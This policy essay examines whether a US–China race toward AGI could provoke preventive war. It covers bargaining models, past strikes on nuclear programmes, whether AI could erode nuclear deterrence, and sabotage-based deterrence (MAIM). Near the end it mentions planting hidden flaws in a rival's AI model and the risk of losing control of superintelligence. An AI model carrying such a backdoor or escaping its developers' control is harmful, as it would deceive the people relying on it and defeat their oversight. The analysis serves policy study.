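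Burdette and Demelash conclude that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. They still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. To attack, leaders would have to believe that the shift was irreversible and would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. They would also have to think that force could prevent this without leading to a general war that might destroy them anyway. Leaders could believe all of this at once, but it would be difficult because an American government that seemed ruthless enough to justify an attack would also seem likely to retaliate heavily.

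There is some evidence that beliefs about AGI change what people are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about a two-country race to AGI. It reports that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. This fits the theory, but the participants were advising an imaginary American government, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

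Real leaders may not believe in AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but doubts that they would do so over superintelligence. Policymakers have no experience of it and little concrete evidence, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief may offer less protection against such a war now that AI companies hold models they consider too dangerous to release and heads of government talk about AI that improves itself. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare for it but could also give them a reason to attack.

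### Two estimates of the shift

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that superintelligence would create an unusually severe commitment problem. Treaties normally hold partly because other countries can punish a violator by cutting trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on every rival, would have no reason to fear such punishment, so its earlier promises would depend entirely on its goodwill. Delaney thinks it more than 50% likely that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence.

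Private information adds to the danger, because two governments could hold very different views of who is ahead. Delaney thinks openness would probably reduce the risk of war, but acknowledges that a country might become more worried if it learned more about a rival's AI.

Some of Delaney's readers did not accept the estimate. One who had investigated the question put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon a rival could use in retaliation. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and its military uses to arrive too gradually to provoke anyone.

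The difference between 10% and 50% can decide whether a state attacks. Suppose the shift would reduce the declining state's chance of winning from 0.4 to zero. If the shift has a 50% chance of happening next year, the state attacks if war costs it less than about 2.2. If the chance is 10%, it does not attack even if war costs it nothing. However, Delaney's figure applies only once a country has built superintelligence alone. If Beijing gave the United States an even chance of doing that within a year, the overall probability of a decisive advantage would be about 25%, just short of the 26% needed to justify an attack when *d* is 1.

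Fearon returned to the subject thirty years after his original article, in the RAND and Perry World House volume on the AGI race, and took a position closer to that of Delaney's critics. He does not think AGI would end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. If he is right, reaching AGI first would not produce the sudden leap in military power that could justify attacking a rival's programme. A nuclear-armed state can stay secure against a much stronger one. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the outcome therefore matters at least as much as conventional strength.

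He also gives reasons to expect a slow shift. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until someone has built the factories, trained the troops and settled thousands of small disagreements about how to do it. AGI cannot remove all of these delays, because many come from people who want different things. In Powell's terms, the delays would spread the fall in the weaker side's chances over several years and leave room for a bargain.

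Fearon objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If it could, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make no sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

Fearon's 2025 argument does not fully answer his 1995 one. The earlier article was about a state that fears a worse peace, which can come about without an invasion. Fearon accepts that AGI could help its first users to seize or defend territory that is less than vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. American AI might therefore weaken China's position in disputes around its borders while leaving China itself safe. China would then have less to gain from a deliberate attack, though the fighting might be no less destructive, so attacking would be much less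 attractive. The exception would be a dispute that Beijing regarded as vital and Washington did not expect to escalate.

This argument concerns what AGI would actually do, but as the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume, leaders will act on what they believe about it.

### Why the leader might attack

The theory applies equally to a declining state that is already behind and to one that is ahead but expects a rival to overtake it. Burdette and Demelash think countries are more likely to attack preventively to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one.

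In the worked example, the stronger state is quicker to attack because it can secure more by fighting now, while its rival still has only one year's prize to offer as a bribe. Suppose the stronger state would win a war today with probability 0.6 and expects this to fall to 0.4 next year. It attacks if war costs it less than 5, whereas the weaker state, facing the same 20-point fall, attacks only if war costs it less than 3. When *d* is 1, a fall of less than 6 points is enough to make the stronger state attack, compared with nearly 8 for the weaker one.

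A country with AGI might also have practical advantages in launching an attack. It would know what the technology could do, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. It could use AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself against retaliation, which would make an attack more effective and reduce the damage it suffered in return. At least one American strategist has urged the government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI.

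A country that is behind has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up soon, but a country with a temporary lead might have more reason to, because it can see its advantage running out. Nothing so far suggests that Washington thinks about Chinese AI in this way. It has responded to Chinese progress with export controls rather than force, though no government has yet faced the loss of a monopoly on AGI.

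### Three nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which governments have seriously considered several times and occasionally carried out.

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and good reason to expect the Soviet Union to build one. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The government never adopted the idea. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

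American officials also thought they had more time. American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely year for the first Soviet test, but it took place in August 1949. Early in 1950, NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war, partly because it would probably not work and partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. Fearon's model does not include morality, although one could count it as part of *d*.

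China's nuclear programme alarmed President Kennedy. In 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop it or tolerate American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage. A State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would do little to change the military balance, since American forces were far stronger, and that an attack would probably only delay the programme. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested a bomb the following month. The bomb used enriched uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, so an attack based on their understanding of the programme might well have missed the most important facilities.

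On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had built for Iraq. Israeli leaders thought that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence and that Saddam Hussein might use one. The target was a single building above ground, and there was reason to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, but Israel suffered no serious consequences.

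The cases fit the four variables fairly well. Israel expected a large shift from a hostile neighbour and could stop it at little risk. The United States expected a slow shift in the 1940s and a small one in the 1960s, and had no reliable way to prevent either. But a good fit is easy to find with only three cases and hindsight about how each turned out. In 1943 Britain supported the sabotage of a Norwegian heavy-water plant to keep Germany from building a bomb. Britain was already at war with Germany and so risked little by attacking, which is some further support for the idea that states are more likely to attack when they have less to lose by it.

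The raid on Osirak also shows how hard it can be to judge whether an attack has worked. Iraq lost its reactor and then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. An attack on an American data centre could similarly persuade Washington to protect its AI projects better and spend far more on them.

In all three cases the country considering an attack had the advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons when its rivals did not, and most experts believe that Israel had them by 1981. The cases therefore support Burdette and Demelash's view that monopolists are more likely to attack, but they are a poor guide to how China will behave while it is behind.

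Stalin's position in 1945 was closer to China's. After Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, helped by spies who had already infiltrated the American project. He did not attack the American plants, but he had no practical way of reaching them. China could at least reach American data centres through a cyberattack.

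## Whether an AI lead can overcome nuclear deterrence

Fearon and Powell assume in their models that one side can win a war. This assumption is disputed for wars between nuclear powers, because the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. An American lead in AI would threaten China most if it took away China's ability to do this.

### From a better model to more power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, sets out five ways AGI could alter the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Some of these could reduce the leader's power, most obviously if it lost control of its own AI. CNAS argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically,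 because a government would have to apply it to a valuable task that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

Economic strength has done little to coerce nuclear-armed states, as Fearon's example of North Korea shows. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the combined economies of the United States and South Korea at about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Information campaigns have not done much better. New military capabilities are therefore more likely to alarm Beijing than either of these, although a much larger economy would help pay for them.

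A better AI model would not by itself enable the United States to threaten China's mobile missile launchers. Even if an American company trained a model that analysed satellite images better than any Chinese model, engineers would have to build an application around it, using secret images and radio intercepts that the company does not have. The armed forces would then have to connect the application to their satellites and weapons, test it and decide who may act on what it finds. The application would also have to keep working after China had hung netting over its roads and placed decoys on them.

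These steps take much longer than the few months that separate the two countries' models. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, called a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They lack clean data, secure systems to run on and clear rules about who has authority. A military can also lose access to the best models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

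Small differences in the speed of adoption can outweigh the lead. If the United States is seven months ahead but takes five years to field a system, while China takes four, China will have the system five months earlier. Security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a study for OpenAI, often regarded adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared the armed forces to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut, because they struggle to adopt the technology available to them.

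The delay could be much shorter where the hardware already exists. American satellites and listening posts collect more data than analysts can read, so better software might improve the search for Chinese weapons without new satellites. Winter-Levy warned that other countries might not notice such a change. They would see a new missile defence system years before it worked.

### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

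An attacker could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods so that each made up for failures in the others. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that an AI leader could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold.

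The number of surviving warheads depends on both the quality of the attack and the size of the target's arsenal.

| Warheads before the attack | Survivors if 90% are destroyed | If 95% | If 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 600 | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

A missile defence that stopped half the surviving warheads would halve these figures. The defender might also be unable to use all the warheads that survived. According to Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, most of China's warheads are for missiles that can reach the United States, but few are normally mounted on them. However, the attacker would have to decide to strike before knowing which column of the table applied.

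American strategists disagree about how many nuclear weapons must survive a first strike to deter one. Most academics think a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that destroying the other nine-tenths would be pointless. The US government has long aimed at "damage limitation" because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. As Acton and Panda explain, its war plans include preemptive strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces, command systems and leaders.

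Winter-Levy thinks this is a political question that no technology can settle. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, thought that a country able to reduce a 300-weapon attack to five weapons might well decide differently about striking first. That seems right for a country that already expects a nuclear attack, but much less likely for one deciding whether to start a war when its survival is not at stake, because five warheads could still kill millions of people.

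By the standard Pimpale sets in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, even a perfect strike on China would not give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, because it would leave Russia's much larger force untouched.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest target. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and engineers design submarines to be quieter than their surroundings. Nuclear-powered submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other.

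AI could combine faint evidence from many instruments to find submarines. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors pick up the disturbance a steel hull causes, and radar satellites may pick up the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale proposes adding satellites that scan the water with lasers, which could find even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Satellites would then lose track of the submarine, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

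Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position, and some sensors would have to be in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the sensors. Chinese submarines tend to stay close to home, where China can protect them. They have to pass through known chokepoints to reach the open ocean, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 review by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, concludes that monitoring even those would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

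The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

Winter-Levy cites a forecast by the researcher Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. The forecast would look weaker if AI sped up the underlying science. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that 20 years of scientific progress would take two. Building the sensors and placing them in the sea would not necessarily go any faster.

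### Finding mobile missiles

China also puts missiles on large trucks, which it hides in tunnels and under bridges and moves at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to looking for them, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures to train on. Even a rough location for a launcher would greatly shrink the area an attacker had to bombard.

Horowitz points out that a launcher can drive away while a missile is on its way, so knowing where it is at one moment is not enough. A missile from the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres if it could drive in every direction. Pimpale notes that a submarine firing on a low trajectory could hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in 10 minutes, which would cut the area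 to about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would make either area four times larger.

An attacker would avoid this problem if it could track the launcher continuously and steer the missile in flight, but it would have to do this for every launcher at once, deep inside China, while also attacking the submarines and silos. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that the defender's best countermeasures are cheap and do not require frontier AI. Netting and dummy trucks give the attacker more places to watch and less confidence in each sighting. In a crisis China could also shoot down satellites, although that would be very provocative.

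Missile silos cannot move and an attacker knows where they are, but they protect China partly by using up American warheads. Planners generally assign two warheads to each silo, so attacking 300 silos would use up 600 warheads, a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys. China might also launch the missiles before the attack arrived.

### Missile defence and the price of countermeasures

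Missile defence has to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them within half an hour. Winter-Levy said that Washington was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not a force the size of Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and recognise decoys. But it would have to learn from data about enemy decoys, and an enemy that expected to be watched could disguise its missile tests to mislead observers.

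Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If AI-assisted engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender could easily keep up. Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit might then stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

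That illustration depends on a hundredfold fall in price, while Pimpale forecasts about a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. That would bring the price of an interceptor down to that of a missile, but Acton and Panda note that the United States has historically needed to fire several interceptors to be sure of destroying one warhead.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration made up about half of one company's spending and 70% of the other's, so if AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall to roughly a half or a third of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. One can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost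 only a few thousand, because the manufacturer sells few and has to recover the cost of designing and testing them. The prices of other components may have less room to fall.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If China were seven months behind, it could start making the same savings seven months later, though with less compute for the engineering. Its missiles and decoys would get cheaper too. An American lead would probably have to last for years to change the economics of missile defence. Even then, China could still deliver nuclear weapons by underwater drone or smuggle them in.

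### Interfering with command and control

An attacker might try to block the order to launch nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The United States relies on more than 150 systems to detect an attack and pass orders to its nuclear forces, and other nuclear powers have comparable networks. AI can do little about command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route, and also the hardest to assess. Even a cyberattack that only delayed retaliation could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers and submarines. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over an early-warning system outright, but thinks AI might find flaws that would let an attacker confuse it.

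Nuclear powers use several separate networks with different software, and some equipment is not digital at all. An intruder would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, and a victim who discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could not test its malware on the real target, so it would have to build a model of a network whose design is closely guarded.

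Cutting off a country's leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

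### Whether superintelligence changes the answer

A superintelligent AI might find ways to overcome nuclear deterrence that nobody has thought of. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Aztecs, unlike China, had no way of destroying their enemy's cities.

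Even Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives reasons superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones might block missile launchers with small explosions, but they would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy do not rule out a breakthrough. In their view, it depends on whether AI improves the attacker's position faster than the defender can adapt. If AI went from subhuman to superhuman within months, one side's forces could be unusually exposed for periods. Even then, the leading country would have to trust its new abilities enough to risk its survival on them. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and take that risk.

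Horowitz's review gives some reason to worry about the answer. He describes three stages in which people trust a new technology too much, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft partly because people trusted the batteries' identification system too much. The opposite error is also common. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, distrusted repeating rifles that already worked well. A president whose advisers are in the first stage might believe the AI system.

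Horowitz acknowledges that his more reassuring arguments depend on how fast AI and other technologies advance. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but it took less than ten. Experts on submarines and missiles could be just as wrong about the pace of progress, although progress in their fields, unlike in mathematics, also requires building hardware such as fleets of drones.

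Military superiority also does not always make opponents obey. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that wonder weapons would transform war but leave important limits on what force can achieve politically.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the stronger case if the lead is only months, because a country does not need the best AI to build decoys or drive its launchers faster. Their case weakens as the lead grows to several years, particularly if AI speeds up science and manufacturing as well as software.

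### The danger of a mistaken fear

China could feel threatened even if no American strike would work. Delaney thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Damage limitation is American policy, so Beijing would not have to imagine hostile intent. It could also expect little warning if American software improved.

A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike can spread out its launchers, let junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. These measures make a disarming strike harder but an accident more likely. In Schelling's model, they would raise *P*, the chance of attacking by mistake, and so give each side more reason to strike first, even though the real gain from a surprise attack had not changed.

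In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Horowitz fears that an officer working with an AI system might defer to it. AI for early warning has to be trained on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to use, and it may fail in situations the simulations left out. He cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events when the aid did not flag them and followed its advice when other evidence showed it was wrong.

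Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want their weapons to work and to stay under their control, so they have good reason to be cautious. AI that detected a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. His main conclusion is that countries confident in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Autocratic governments may be more tempted to take such risks, because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between the leader and the weapons. China, though, agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

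### China's nuclear build-up

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts the number at 620 (reported in Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). Either figure is about 6% of the 9,745 warheads that *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts in the world's military stockpiles.

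The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2019 and a little over 600 in 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Starting from SIPRI's figure for January 2026, China would have to add between 75 and 95 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by then, which is close to its average rate between 2019 and 2024. The estimates for 2026 are hardly higher than the Pentagon's for 2024, which could mean that production has slowed or only that organisations count warheads differently.

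By January 2026, China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north and was finishing 30 more silos in its eastern mountains, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

AI did not start China's nuclear build-up. Researchers found the silo fields in northern China in satellite images in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) uses Chinese sources to dispute the common view in Washington that Beijing is rushing to match the American arsenal. Zhang argues that since the 1960s, Chinese leaders have based the size and shape of the force on their judgments about their main adversary. A force meant to deter the United States has to survive much better surveillance and missile defence than one meant to deter the Soviet Union.

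Whatever China's reason for building them, the new warheads make its deterrent less vulnerable to an American lead in AI. An attack that destroyed 95% of China's arsenal would have left about 10 warheads in 2019. It would leave about 30 now, and 50 if the Pentagon's forecast is right. If Horowitz is right about confidence, a larger force should also make Beijing less inclined to automate its nuclear forces or put them on hair-trigger alert. The build-up may therefore improve crisis stability.

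China's hundreds of new silos are bad for arms-race stability, because American planners who want to be able to limit the damage from a nuclear attack see them as a reason for more American warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Acton and Panda expect a three-way race with Russia that would leave the United States no better off. They also expect Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, to provoke larger Chinese and Russian forces well before it can stop many missiles.

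Pimpale warns that building more weapons would help China only for a while, because a country with much better AI could counter each new silo for less than it cost to build. For now, China has the industrial advantage. The United States aims to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year, but Los Alamos, the only laboratory now producing them, has recently made fewer than ten a year. AI might improve factory design, but Acton and Panda think that expanding American nuclear production would take decades even with unlimited money. Until at least the early 2030s, China can probably add warheads faster than the United States can add reliable ways of destroying them.

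## Sabotage of a rival's AI projects as a deterrent

China's new warheads make an American first strike less likely to succeed, but they do not stop American companies from building more powerful AI. A government that feared such AI could threaten to sabotage the projects developing it. These threats are central to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues described in March 2025.

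### The logic of MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence to disable the project rather than wait, because the project threatens its survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. A rival that keeps control can impose its will on everyone else, while losing control would put everyone in danger. The risk of losing control would give Beijing a reason for sabotage even if it fully trusted American intentions.

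*Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned with fully automated AI research. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. At that speed, a seven-month head start would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace.

They describe a series of escalating responses. A worried state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, which might leave a finished model worse than its developers expected, and after that to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Next would come physical attacks on data centres, which they consider probably unnecessary. The most severe step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet,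 the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. Any state that seeks a monopoly must therefore expect some rival to stop it. They call MAIM the default because it doesn't need a treaty as long as states all recognise this situation.

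"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments should maintain the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. The AI powers would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They would also make their readiness for sabotage known, build large data centres away from cities, and work out how to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The paper predicts that the resulting standoff would delay superintelligence and give both sides a reason to accept inspections.

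Deterrence by sabotage is both a forecast and a recommendation, and Delaney separates the two. Someone could expect China to sabotage American AI and still think the sabotage would be a catastrophe. Delaney also collects the arguments on each side, from critics at RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja.

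### The red line and who can see it

AI development may not include any event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. The United States could add compute and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious threshold, but it comes in degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists people, but a rival would have little reason to feel safer just because a few people still approved the experiments.

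Defenders of MAIM answer that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but Delaney thinks Russia would behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Beijing could also show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Russia and NATO both know where the border is and can see a plane cross it, while rivals in AI might disagree about whether anything had happened at all.

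Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI projects closely, since American security is probably too weak to prevent it. MAIM works best if AI takes off over months or years. If it took weeks, China might find out too late, and if it took decades, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Even at the right speed, Chinese officials could misread good information. Influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

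In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) found it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. A calculation supports them. Suppose one in five large AI projects is dangerous, and a spy agency judges each project correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 projects, it would correctly flag about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 16 of the 80 harmless ones. A government that acted on every warning would attack as many harmless projects as dangerous ones.

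Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry them out by examining a rival's code on site and reporting only whether the rival was keeping its promises. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand such inspections. But if China and the United States could agree on inspections that intrusive, they might not need the threat.

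MAIM also complicates the case for better security at AI companies. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might not want American labs to adopt the strictest protections, because rivals need to be able to observe and interfere with the labs' work. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the labs to keep their model weights away from terrorists, so the labs would need security that stops a terrorist group but not a Chinese intelligence agency. That is possible, because the two have very different resources, but few companies would aim for it. Security at that level would also let China steal the models, which would shrink the American lead and give China less reason for sabotage.

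### Whether the threat is credible

RAND researchers object most bluntly to the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. As Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later summarised their objection, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, as Delaney points out, so Washington might dismiss a serious one.

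Ideas about what is acceptable in war can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so data centres have already become military targets. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, and it did not have to strike American soil. Delaney thinks a Chinese attack on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

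The defenders' better answer is that China could use cyberattacks instead of missiles. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, and a victim is unlikely to start a war over one. That makes the threat of a cyberattack believable, but also less frightening.

Sabotage is a weak punishment because a country that gives in to the threat has to abandon its project anyway. If it continues and is sabotaged, it also loses the money it has spent, but continuing gives it some chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100 to the country and holding back is worth 0. If failure is worth -10, racing makes sense unless the rival has at least a 91% chance of stopping it. If failure also meant a war, and so was worth -900, a 10% chance would be enough to deter it.

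Nuclear deterrence works even when retaliation is unlikely, because the punishment would be so much worse than restraint. Limited sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed in order to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr do not find credible the threats that are severe enough to deter even when they are unlikely to be carried out.

Secrecy weakens the threat further. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may never realise what happened and is less likely to retaliate. But a company that blames its own engineers for a bad result will not conclude that Beijing wants it to stop, so the sabotage may delay that project but will not deter the next one.

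### Whether the damage would last

Delaney counts sabotage as serious if it delays American AI by at least six months. An attack on one company might cause a much shorter delay, because another American company could be only weeks behind. If China had an 80% chance of stopping each of three leading projects, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 51% chance of stopping all three, far below 91%.

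The United States could also move its AI into hardened underground sites, or spread a single training run across many places. Delaney answers that compute is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to attack, and that protecting it would slow the Americans down and perhaps let China catch up. More drastically, China could set off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but this would be a nuclear attack on the United States.

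China might achieve more by undermining trust in American models than by destroying data centres. It could plant a hidden flaw in a model, or falsely claim to have done so, and the Pentagon might then hesitate to use the model for anything important. If Beijing mainly fears the military use of American AI, that hesitation could help China as much as a delay in training. A false claim would probably become less effective once American engineers had looked for the flaw and found nothing, though they could never be certain that the model was sound.

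Timing also works against the attacker. RAND researchers argued that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could use it to block the attack. A saboteur therefore has to act early, when the evidence of danger is weakest and the target has the most time to recover.

### Keeping a limited attack limited

Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to discuss the escalation ladder in advance so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. But a rival cannot shut down AI development without disrupting other activities, because the same data centre may train a new model one month and serve businesses or the armed forces the next. Delaney warns that, as AI becomes more important to the economy and the military, the victim may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

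Washington might also blame the wrong country. Under MAIM, any rival that felt threatened could resort to sabotage. Russia may have more reason to do so than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means. A Russian attack that looked Chinese could start a crisis between Washington and Beijing even though both had been trying to avoid one.

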